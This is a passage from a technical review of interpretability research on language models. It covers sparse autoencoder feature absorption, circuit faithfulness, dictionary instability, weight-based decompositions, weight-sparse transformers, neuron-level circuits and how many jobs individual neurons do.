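$$p_{\text{other}} + (2 - \delta)\, p_{\text{short}},$$

where $p_{\text{short}}$ is the frequency of "short" and $p_{\text{other}}$ that of all other S words. The total is lowest when $\delta = 1$ and the general feature is completely silent on "short". If "short" makes up 0.1% of tokens and other S words 5%, absorption lowers the total from 0.052 to 0.051. The saving is small, but it costs nothing in accuracy.

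This calculation allows the specific feature's direction to have a length greater than 1. If the length must stay at 1, as in the autoencoders described earlier, absorption still lowers the total activation on "short", but from 2 to about 1.41 instead of to 1.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism with artificial data containing four known features. An autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. Absorption appeared when a specific feature occurred only together with a general one. A weaker form appeared when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, and the general feature's activation then fell from 1 to 0.67 whenever both were present.

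Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model autoencoder they tested. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features. Allowing more active features made the first-letter features miss fewer cases but caused more false alarms, and no feature matched the accuracy of a linear probe. The measured rates are probably too low, because the researchers counted only cases where the general feature did not activate at all and one other feature clearly dominated.

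Attribution on the single prompt "short" would pick out feature 1085, so the circuit would contain the feature that carries the word's first letter. However, the feature would be labeled "short", which doesn't indicate this role. Someone who ablated feature 6510 to remove the model's knowledge of which words start with S would leave that knowledge intact for "short".

### Circuits that miss the important feature

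A circuit that covers many prompts can leave out the feature with the highest attribution score on some of them. For words that begin with E, two features in layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B have attribution scores about ten times as high as any other, averaged over 5,000 first-letter prompts. A small circuit for the task would keep these two and ablate the rest. But on about a fifth of the prompts, including one with the token "Env", a different feature has the highest score.

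The feature directions don't fit absorption well, though it seems the obvious explanation. An absorbing feature should share part of its direction with the general feature it replaces. But the top feature had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with either of the two main features in only 6% of the failures, whereas nearly a quarter of all features in the dictionary exceed that threshold. The missing features may instead be backups that raise the score of "E" when the main features don't. These results come from one task in one layer, and they rest on attribution scores, which ablation might not confirm.

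A circuit averaged over prompts leaves out features that matter on particular prompts, as in Li and Subramani's indirect-object results. This is a reason to trace each prompt separately.

A circuit for a single prompt can also fail to explain why the model predicts a particular token. Researchers applied the automatic method of Marks and colleagues to GPT-2 small to explain predictions such as "Jordan" after "The biggest name in basketball is Michael". On each of five prompts, they examined the most important feature just before the output. That feature clearly promoted the predicted token in only two cases, a closing parenthesis after "Copyright (C" and "question" after "To be or not to be, that is the". On "Make America Great", which the model completes with "Again", the top feature promoted capitalised transition words in general.

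The graph identified parts that affected the prediction, but tracing the two successful cases back a step didn't explain why the model made it. The strongest inputs to both features included the same feature for casual exclamations, and the other strong inputs had no clear meaning.

Five prompts are a small sample, and several features together might explain a prediction that the top feature alone doesn't. The researchers blamed the autoencoders, which describe each place in the model separately, and suggested that cross-layer transcoders would do better. Lindsey and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders to explain some predictions, but only for a minority of their prompts.

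### Different dictionaries for the same model

If features are the natural parts of a model, different dictionaries should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its members can't be broken down further. They tested whether dictionaries find such a set, mainly using eight dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2 small, ranging in size from 768 to 98,304 features.

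Researchers tested completeness by adding features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, one at a time. Features with no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction, while those that closely resembled an existing feature tended to make it worse, because the same information was then included twice. The 1,536-feature dictionary had 657 features with no close counterpart in the 768-feature dictionary, including one for the phrase "make sure".

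Small dictionaries leave things out, as expected, but a more troubling problem is that large dictionaries contain single features for combinations of properties. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with one feature for each colour and shape has six features and uses two of them to represent a blue square. A dictionary with one feature for each combination has nine features and uses only one, so it incurs a lower sparsity penalty even though it contains no new information.

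Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of a large dictionary. This autoencoder split the "Einstein" feature into parts that include scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five candidates 73% of the time. The parts also resembled the features of small dictionaries. However, they accounted for only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, so many features may contain something that the parts don't capture.

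The size of the dictionary can change the circuit. One dictionary might give a single "Einstein" node, while another gives separate nodes for "scientist" and "Germany", each with its own edges. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. They studied only two models and did not test very large dictionaries.

Dictionaries of the same size also differ in the features they contain. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired each feature with a counterpart in the other dictionary and counted it as shared if the two features' encoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and so did their decoder vectors. In an MLP of Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared only 30% of them.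 In Pythia-160M, dictionaries of 32,768 features shared 42%. Even among nine dictionaries, about 35% of features appeared in only one.

Many of the unshared features were easy to describe, so a single dictionary is likely to miss some interpretable features. The overlap depends on the training method. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between autoencoders trained with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty than between TopK autoencoders, which keep only the $k$ largest activations on each input. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable across seeds with $k = 64$, about 56% with $k = 128$ and almost none with $k = 256$.

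The best defence of these dictionaries is that the features that differ between them matter less. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. Most reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Unstable features were active less often, so the researchers removed four of them for every stable feature to make the comparison fair. Removing the stable features still harmed both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial things, such as fragments of words.

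Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different runs occupy similar subspaces, even though the individual directions differ. For example, suppose one dictionary has features along the three axes of a three-dimensional space, and another has the directions

$$\tfrac13(2, 2, -1), \qquad \tfrac13(2, -1, 2), \qquad \tfrac13(-1, 2, 2).$$

The highest cosine similarity between a feature in one dictionary and a feature in the other is 2/3. If two features must have a similarity of at least 0.7 to match, the dictionaries have no features in common, even though they cover the same space. A circuit could treat the whole space as one node, which would make the node reproducible but would not explain what happens inside it.

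The researchers also pooled features from many runs and built a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary dictionary, so choosing stable features need not reduce accuracy much. However, a stable feature can still be a combination of simpler ones, or fail to activate on some relevant inputs because a more specific feature has absorbed them.

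### Good scores on random networks

Researchers often defend a dictionary by showing that its features are easy to describe. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this standard by training autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder and used the descriptions to judge which tokens activated them.

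In many settings, the scores for random and trained models were similar, especially for the larger models. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared. This control scored close to chance, so the test can detect when there is nothing consistent to describe.

A random network can pass because it still treats each token consistently. If a word always enters the network as the same vector, a feature can respond to that word, and the feature is easy to describe correctly, for example as "the word 'percent'". The random networks' features tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as we would expect if they represent more abstract properties.

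Heap and colleagues argue that a high average description score is not enough to show that autoencoders find something of value in trained models, though they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing. They recommend comparing every result with a random network. Interventions such as swapping "Texas" for "California" are better evidence than descriptions, because a random network can't name capitals.

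### Features with more than one dimension

In all of these dictionaries, a feature is a single direction that can be more or less active, but models don't represent every concept that way. Leask and colleagues mention a group of GPT-2 features that together arrange the days of the week in a circle. Engels and colleagues cite similar circular representations in Mistral and Llama models.

Suppose a model places the seven days of the week at equal intervals around a circle, with Monday at the coordinates (1, 0). Along the first axis, Monday is at 1 and both Tuesday and Sunday are at 0.62, so that direction alone can't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday. Locating a day on the circle requires a second direction.

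An autoencoder can get around this by learning seven features, one for each day. But if the model computes "three days later" by rotating the circle by three sevenths of a turn, a circuit with a node for each day would show seven separate edges, from Monday to Thursday, from Tuesday to Friday and so on. The circuit would predict the right answers without showing that the model applies the same rotation to every day. If a concept varied continuously around the circle, two autoencoders might divide it at different points, which could explain some of the disagreement between seeds.

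Treating the whole plane as one node would preserve the rule, but the edges would then have to be transformations, such as rotations, instead of single numbers. Someone would also have to decide which directions belong together. Even a plane or larger subspace may not be enough, because Engels and colleagues also cite "onion-like" features in small recurrent networks that no linear subspace contains. These examples show that some features aren't single directions, but they don't show how common such features are in language models.

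### Decomposing weights instead of activations

Another approach is to look for the parts of a computation in the model's weights. SAEs and transcoders describe activations with functions that differ from the model's own, so it is hard to tell from a feature circuit which weights to change. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) proposes splitting the weights into components that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on any one input. It improves on an earlier method whose components were each as large as the whole model. The earlier method selected components by their attribution scores, while the newer one learns to predict which are needed (*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, 2025).

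Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, developed this into a method called VPD and applied it to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top .$$

Piece $c$ reads an input $x$ along $v_c$ and writes $(v_c \cdot x)\,u_c$. An MLP's input matrix is already a sum of such pieces, one per neuron, where piece $j$ reads along $k_j$ and writes only to neuron $j$. VPD's pieces can each write to several neurons, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. An extra component holds the difference between the matrix and the sum of the pieces, so VPD also has an equivalent of an error node.

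The main test is whether the pieces that seem unnecessary on an input can be removed without changing the output. Suppose one piece raises an output by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both may look unnecessary, but removing only one changes the output by 5. VPD therefore requires the output to stay about the same when any combination of unnecessary pieces is removed, in whole or in part. The stochastic method tries random combinations during training, while VPD searches for the ones that change the output most.

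Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders. Under standard training, VPD gave a better balance between reconstruction and the number of active units. Its pieces were about as easy to interpret as the transcoders' units and less prone to splitting. In attention layers, a piece typically spans several heads. Two such pieces, one for queries and one for keys, together detect "it" followed by a form of "to be". The researchers also edited weights by hand to rewrite the part of the model that predicts emotions.

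The main limit is the size of the model. A post also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", but it is unknown whether the pieces stay interpretable in models thousands of times larger.

### Training models with sparse weights

It may be easier to train a model with clean parts than to find clean parts in an ordinary one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

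Sparse weights also mean that the coordinates of the residual stream are no longer arbitrary. Rotating the stream would make many of the zero weights nonzero, so training favors features that line up with the coordinates.

Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it with everything else mean-ablated. Circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Ablating only the circuit severely harmed performance on the task, so the rest of the model could not do the task well without it.

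The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One MLP neuron detects a quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines which kind of mark closes it. The two neurons and the parts of the head have 41 edges, 32 of which this circuit doesn't use. Some of the circuit's nodes had the same meaning throughout the training data, but others did not.

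Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two open brackets in ten tokens has an average of 0.2, which is above the threshold. With the same two brackets in 40 tokens, the average is 0.05, so we would expect the model to wrongly treat the list as flat.

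Gao and colleagues tested this prediction, and the model did fail on long lists. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Predicting an error on new inputs is strong evidence for a circuit, since a description fitted only to the original examples would be unlikely to predict it. But the researchers chose to interpret circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day of work.

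*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be interpreted one at a time, far more than in Pythia-70M, an ordinary model.

These sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues doubt that the method will ever produce a leading model. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. We can't infer from the clean neurons in these models whether neurons in ordinary models are clean, because the training was designed to produce clean neurons. To study an existing model, they trained a sparse one alongside it, with learned maps that translate activations between the two. The early results are promising, but the maps resemble sparse autoencoders and could introduce errors of their own.

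## Are circuits smaller in features than in neurons?

Arora and colleagues found that neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B are about as small as feature circuits when the neurons are the hidden units of the MLPs. They were rerunning the agreement benchmark of Marks and colleagues, which had given a different result in Pythia-70M. There, about 100 features recovered most of the behaviour, while about 1,500 "neurons" recovered only half of it. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, followed the same procedure with a different attribution method and got the same two figures. But most of the "neurons" in the original test were coordinates in spaces with no privileged basis.

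### Hidden units instead of output coordinates

An MLP neuron usually writes to every coordinate of the MLP's output. Suppose a neuron's output vector is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and its activation is 2, so the MLP's output is (1, 1, 1, 1). A later layer that reads along the neuron's output vector gets 2. A circuit of hidden units needs only this neuron to preserve that reading, but a circuit of output coordinates needs all four, because each contributes only 0.5. In Llama 3.1 8B, the MLP outputs have 4,096 coordinates instead of four.

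Arora and colleagues first switched from output coordinates to hidden units while keeping integrated gradients as the attribution method. Circuits of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates, even though the model has 3.5 times as many hidden units. A few hidden units had very high attribution scores, so a circuit needed fewer units to account for most of the effect. The highest-scoring hidden units were spread across the model's whole depth, while the highest-scoring output coordinates were concentrated in the last two layers.

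Sparse autoencoder features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons at this point. The remaining gap closed when the researchers changed the attribution method.

### Relevance patching

Ordinary attribution relies on gradients, which can be badly wrong about large changes. Relevance patching (RelP) takes the gradient from a simplified copy of the model instead:

$$\text{score} = (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial \tilde{m}}{\partial a},$$

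where $\tilde{m}$ is the quantity of interest in the copy. The copy has the same activations and output as the original on the prompt being studied. It differs only in the backward pass, where RelP treats parts of the nonlinear operations as constants.

| Operation | Rule in the backward pass |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the residual stream before each block | Hold the divisor constant |
| Swish, which multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1 | Hold that factor constant |
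| Attention | Hold the attention weights constant |
| Multiplying the gate by the up-projection | Halve the gradient |

The rule for Swish matters most where the function is nearly flat. At a gate reading of −1.28, Swish reaches its minimum of −0.28 and its slope is zero, so an ordinary gradient assigns zero attribution to anything that affects the neuron through its gate. RelP instead uses the sigmoid factor, about 0.22, as the slope.

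The halving prevents double counting. If a gated neuron has a gate reading of 3 and an up-projection reading of 2, its activation is 0.953 × 3 × 2 ≈ 5.7, where 0.953 is the Swish factor. Multiplying each reading by its gradient gives 5.7 for the gate and 5.7 for the up-projection, which add up to twice the activation. With the gradients halved, each gets about 2.9, and the two add up to the activation. Without this rule, a path's score would double at each gated MLP, so a path through five of them would score 32 times too high.

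Rezaei Jafari and colleagues checked the scores on indirect-object sentences by swapping activations and measuring the effects. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the measured effects had a correlation of 0.956 with RelP's estimates and 0.006 with those from ordinary gradients. RelP's improvement over gradients was smaller for attention outputs.

In the Pythia-70M test, RelP and integrated gradients found feature circuits of similar faithfulness, although RelP needed one backward pass and integrated gradients needed ten. RelP found somewhat better neuron circuits, but they still needed about 1,500 nodes to reproduce half the behaviour. This suggests that the choice of unit mattered more than the choice of attribution method. Arora and colleagues found that RelP only matched the average score of a simpler gradient method for circuits of attention heads and whole MLP blocks in Llama 3.1.

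RelP also gives a neuron no credit for changing where a later head attends, because it holds attention weights constant. Arora and colleagues ran their final ablations on the original model, so leaving out an important neuron for this reason should lower the measured faithfulness.

### About 200 neurons for agreement

With both changes, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The model has 458,752 neurons at each token position. The researchers chose the neurons using 300 pairs of sentences for each of the benchmark's four templates and tested them on 40 new pairs.

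The comparison slightly favoured features, since the feature circuits could include error nodes. When the researchers chose units without using paired sentences, neurons gave smaller circuits than features. Neuron circuits were also nearly as small as feature circuits in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the 2B model, quadrupling the dictionary size did not make feature circuits noticeably smaller.

However, the benchmark covers only one grammatical skill. In every sentence of a template, the subject is at the same position and the model chooses between two forms of a verb, so under mean ablation the circuit has to supply only the difference between singular and plural. The attention heads also keep running when the nodes are MLP neurons. The 200 neurons are therefore enough to control the choice of verb form but not to produce a sentence that needs a verb.

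Templates also make the same neurons more likely to matter in every example. In Li and Subramani's tasks, few neurons recurred across examples, so a single small set might not work as well there. Patel and colleagues' graphs for questions about capitals had about three times as many neurons as features. Those graphs used transcoders, which the agreement benchmark did not include.

The connections between neurons are much less sparse than the neurons themselves. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to reach 80% faithfulness. They tested only edges between neurons, so we don't know whether a circuit of features would need fewer. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

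### A test on facts that favours features

Neurons might be a less suitable unit for factual knowledge than for grammar. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) used sentences such as "The official language of Republic of Ingushetia is", which Gemma 2 should complete with "Russian". They ablated the neurons or features most involved in each fact and measured how much of the correct answer's probability this removed.

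| Units ablated | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | 45% | 43% |
| Features of the MLP activations | 73% | 78% |
| Features of the residual stream after the MLP | 85% | 84% |

These neurons are the hidden units of the MLPs, so the comparison does not have the flaw Arora and colleagues found in the agreement benchmark. Chen and colleagues selected them with a form of integrated gradients, but RelP might have found more influential ones.

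The way they ablated features is a bigger problem. To ablate neurons, they set only those neurons' activations to zero. To ablate features, they replaced the model's activation vector with the autoencoder's reconstruction, minus the chosen features. This also discards whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so the measured loss combines the effects of removing the features and removing this reconstruction error.

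Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.8, which falls to 0.5 when the full reconstruction replaces the activations and to 0.2 when the chosen features are also removed. The reported loss would be 75%, but removing the features lowered the probability by only 60%, from 0.5 to 0.2. A fair test would use the full reconstruction as the baseline, or keep the reconstruction error in place as Marks and colleagues did.

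Two other results do not depend on this substitution. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each unit and used it to predict activations on new sentences. In Gemma 2 2B, its predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.63 on average for residual stream features and 0.18 for neurons. Each score used only six sentences, but the gap is large and appeared in both models.

Chen and colleagues also taught the models 1,500 invented private facts, such as phone numbers, and then tried to erase them by setting weights to zero. After erasure based on features, the models failed about 70% of reworded questions about the private facts and still answered about 70% of unrelated questions correctly. After erasure based on neurons, they failed about 25% of the reworded questions and answered about 20% of the unrelated ones correctly.

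This looks like the side effects we would expect from deleting neurons that each serve several facts. But the neuron method deleted everything a selected neuron writes, while the feature method deleted only selected weights. Some of the feature method's advantage may therefore come from its finer edit, and researchers could also try deleting only some of a neuron's weights.

### Looking for groups without choosing a task

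In all these tests, researchers chose the task first and then looked for the units involved. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, worked in the other direction. They looked for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that repeatedly matter together, and only then asked what each group does:

1. On each of about ten million passages of text, they scored every neuron at the last token by its activation times the gradient of the top prediction's log probability, ignoring the sign. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer.
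2. They linked pairs of neurons that appeared together in these lists much more often than chance would predict. For example, two neurons that each appear on 1% of ten million passages should coincide about 1,000 times by chance, and would need to coincide about 1,250 times to be linked.
3. An algorithm divided the resulting network into groups, which the researchers call communities. They ran it at six settings, from coarse to fine, and kept groups of up to 128 neurons.
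4. They tested the groups by zero ablation at the last token of another ten million passages.

A group of neurons passes the test on a passage if it meets three conditions within some or all of the layers it spans. Ablating the group must change the prediction substantially. Ablating all the other neurons in those layers must change it only slightly. Ablating all the neurons in those layers, including the group, must change it substantially, which rules out layers that hardly matter. For the second and third conditions, the researchers did not ablate a few neurons that are important on more than 20% of passages.

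They measured change by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are the same and grows as they become more different. They counted a divergence of at least 0.7 as a substantial change and one of at most 0.2 as a small change. If the model was originally certain of the next token, a divergence of 0.7 means that the token's probability has fallen to about 50%, and 0.2 means a fall to about 82%.

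### Six neurons for the word after "an"

One group of six neurons, in six layers between layers 2 and 14, promotes words starting with a vowel after "an". Given "Diagnostic services play an", the model normally predicts "essential", but without these neurons it predicts "crucial".

Shilov and colleagues tested the group on 8,000 passages ending in "an", whether or not the group mattered on them. Ablating the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while ablating six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. They then kept only the six neurons and four others that are nearly always important, out of 86,016 in those six layers. The predictions hardly changed, with a median divergence of 0.053. Because the MLPs in the other 26 layers were still running, this shows only that the ten neurons are enough for what these six layers contribute, not for the whole prediction.

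To see what each of the six neurons contributes, the researchers ablated every possible combination of them on 100 passages, with nearly all the other neurons in those layers also ablated.

| Members of the group removed | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Neurons 11888 (layer 14) and 3846 (layer 5) | 0.65 |
| Those two and neuron 14182 (layer 12) | 2.20 |
| All except neuron 11888 | 0.68 |
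| All six | 4.56 |

Neuron 11888 produces most of the effect when the other five neurons are absent, but removing it changes little when they are present. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. Someone who ablated the neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered, much as the backup heads in GPT-2 small hide the importance of the name mover heads.

Redundancy also means that a circuit has no single size. Neurons 11888 and 3846 together reproduce the predictions almost as well as all six, with a divergence of 0.07. A circuit of just these two would be highly faithful but incomplete, because the other four can produce much of the same behavior without them.

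Not every group is redundant. Another group helps the model copy a name from earlier in the text, such as "Delta" from the filename "Delta.exe". Removing a single layer-23 neuron from that group raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### Neurons that add

A group of neurons can also carry out a calculation. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. We might have expected it to move six steps around a circle instead, because models represent months and weekdays in circles. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activations from the August question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114.

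The addition takes place largely in 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. Ablating them lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Ablating all the other neurons in the layer instead left accuracy at 86%, with most of the errors on sums of two large numbers. The neurons important for months, weekdays and hours were all among these 28, except one for hours, so the model uses much the same mechanism for all four tasks.

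Feucht and colleagues found the neurons by first finding directions. They trained a search procedure to locate a small subspace of the residual stream that holds the answer, meaning that swapping its contents between two prompts also swaps their answers. For addition, the subspace had 16 dimensions. They then selected the neurons in layer 18 that write mostly or partly into it. If $d$ is the vector a neuron writes and $d_{\text{sub}}$ is the part of it inside the subspace, the condition was

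$$\frac{\lVert d_{\text{sub}} \rVert}{\lVert d \rVert} > 0.4.$$

A random vector with 4,096 coordinates would typically score about 0.06, so the threshold is demanding.

Explaining what the neurons do also requires the directions. Each neuron's activation rises and falls regularly as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. A neuron with a period of 10 responds the same way to sums of 13 and 23, so its activation alone seems to have no simple meaning. Neurons with the same period write into the same plane, where their vectors add up to an arrow whose angle gives the remainder when the sum is divided by that period. For 18 + 4, the arrows for periods 10 and 20 both point to 2, and the arrow for period 50 points to 22. Together, the arrows identify the answer.

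The two neurons with a period of 2 indicate whether the sum is odd or even. Ablating just these two shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours, such as from 14 to 13 and 15. The neurons are few, and each has a regular role, but a graph that listed 28 neurons without the planes they write into would not explain how the model adds.

*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* takes the combination further.

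The method in that 2026 paper builds each feature direction from a small number of neurons that tend to be active together. In Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, these features steered the model's output better than sparse autoencoder features did, and related features often shared neurons. If a feature combines five neurons, it is one node in a feature circuit and five in a neuron circuit, although both describe the same activity. A difference in node counts may therefore reflect only how many neurons each node contains.

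### The passages that remain unexplained

Shilov and colleagues found a group of neurons that passed their tests for 10.3% of passages. A group can pass by explaining the contribution of just one layer. A single group explained at least four layers for 8.7% of passages and at least twelve for 3.3%. Groups of at most 16 neurons explained at least one layer for 6.7% of passages.

Some groups would pass by luck. In a smaller experiment, the researchers shuffled neurons between groups, keeping each group's size and layers the same. The shuffled groups explained about 3% of passages, compared with about 10% for the real ones. A shuffled group might pass because it happens to contain a neuron that is critical by itself, like the one for copying names.

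Most of the groups do fairly simple things. A language model classified 42% of them as completing common phrases such as "each other", another 20% as lowering the probability of a particular word, and only 4% as retrieving information or computing something. Grammar accounts for 3% of the groups but 15% of the explained passages, because a rule like the one for "an" applies often.

The other 90% of passages don't necessarily depend on features spread over many neurons. The method analyses only the last token, so it misses neurons that act earlier in the text. At each setting, the algorithm puts a neuron in only one group, which breaks up groups that share neurons. Rare behaviours may not occur often enough to produce a link. A passage also counts as explained only if ablating some set of layers changes the prediction substantially, whichever units the model uses.

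The addition neurons give some idea of how much the attribution step misses. Among the 40 neurons in layer 18 with the highest average scores on addition problems, Shilov and colleagues found 17 of the 28 that Feucht and colleagues had identified. For weekdays, they found 14 of 15. The full search produced an addition group of eight neurons, spread over layers 18 and 19.

Some of the unexplained passages may still involve computations that no small group of neurons can account for. Testing this would require running the same search with learned features, on the same passages and with reconstruction errors left in place. If small groups of features explained many of these passages, that would be good evidence that some computations use few features but many neurons. If features failed on the same passages, the computations might be spread over many units of either kind, or the search might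 be failing to find small circuits of both kinds.

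## Does a neuron in a current language model do one job or several?

A circuit of 200 neurons is hard to interpret if each neuron might be doing any of several jobs. In October and November 2026, researchers at the startup Goodfire and in Anthropic's fellowship programme argued that this is a smaller problem in current language models than most of the field had assumed.

Researchers don't all count a neuron's jobs in the same way. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, starts mainly from the text that activates the neuron. His colleagues look at the circuits it takes part in, and the Anthropic fellows look at what it writes to the residual stream. A neuron can have several jobs when counted by the text that activates it, but only one when counted by what it writes.

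### The 90% estimate

Neurons in current models are gated, so their activations can be positive or negative. Cammarata counts the two signs separately and calls them poles. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

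Neurons look simpler when researchers count poles (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation) than when they count whole neurons. If 90% of poles have one main job, and the two poles of a neuron are independent, then both poles have one main job in 81% of neurons. Many of those neurons would have two jobs, one for each sign. This difference matters little for a circuit that explains a single prompt, because a neuron has only one sign at each token position and the graph can record which. It matters more when researchers ablate a neuron across a whole dataset, because that removes both jobs.

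The estimate also counts every pole equally. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, so 2 to 4% of them would be 40,000 to 80,000, and these could have a disproportionately large effect on the model's behaviour.

Cammarata gives the figure little weight. He put it back in the essay because early reviewers felt lost without a rough number. He also examined smaller sets of neurons more closely, counting only strong activations, and found that about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures. This standard is easier to meet, since a neuron with three related jobs would pass.

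### Recursive generalization

Cammarata thinks most of the remaining polysemanticity comes from the way neurons grow during training, which he calls recursive generalization. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that it responds to two unrelated things. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2021 paper Cammarata co-wrote, introduced the idea in a subsection, before he had watched neurons grow.

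If a network puts features on the same neuron because they rarely occur together, as superposition proposes, there should be no particular connection between them. Under recursive generalization, each new input should resemble something the neuron already detects, and the connecting step should be visible in copies of the model saved earlier in training. For the "iy" neuron, we would expect a copy in which it responds to "diy" but not yet to "do it yourself". A copy in which it responded to "iy" and "do it yourself" but not to "diy" would be evidence against recursive generalization.

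Without such copies, it is easy to find a connection after the fact, such as linking cats to cars through the name "Jaguar". As a control, researchers could pair passages that activate one randomly chosen neuron with passages that activate another, and ask the same judge to connect them. If the judge succeeded for half of these random pairs, finding a connection between passages that activate the same neuron would be weak evidence that training produced it.

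### How much do weak activations matter?

How many jobs a neuron does depends on whether weak activations count. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technologies of the period. Another responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. He says that including weak activations usually adds related things to the list of what a neuron responds to, rather than making it incomprehensible.

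There are also different ways to set the threshold. Suppose that in a million tokens, a neuron has activations of 8 to 10 on 50 tokens about the *Titanic* and 2 to 4 on 5,000 tokens about other voyages. If we count activations above half the maximum, we get only the 50 *Titanic* tokens. If we count the top 1% of tokens, we get 10,000, of which only 50 are about the *Titanic*. Percentiles are the more common choice, but Cammarata prefers to rely on each neuron's own range and is wary of applying one standard to all neurons.

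In this example, the weak activations add up to about 15,000, compared with 450 for the strong ones. Whether we can ignore the weak activations depends on what the model does with them, which researchers can test by ablation.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, reports this test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many separate MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero on each token raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

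If the loss were 2.0 before the ablation, for example, it would rise to 2.058, and the typical probability of the correct token (the geometric mean) would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%. The ablated neurons differ from token to token, so the result doesn't mean that the model could do without 92.2% of its neurons.

An average over ordinary text can hide larger damage to particular abilities. Tigges and colleagues describe restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations, presumably those whose gate and up-projection readings are both negative. These activations tend to be small because Swish never goes below −0.28. With an up-projection reading of −2, for example, the activation can't exceed 0.56. A rule that keeps only the largest activations would discard many of them, even if the model needs them.

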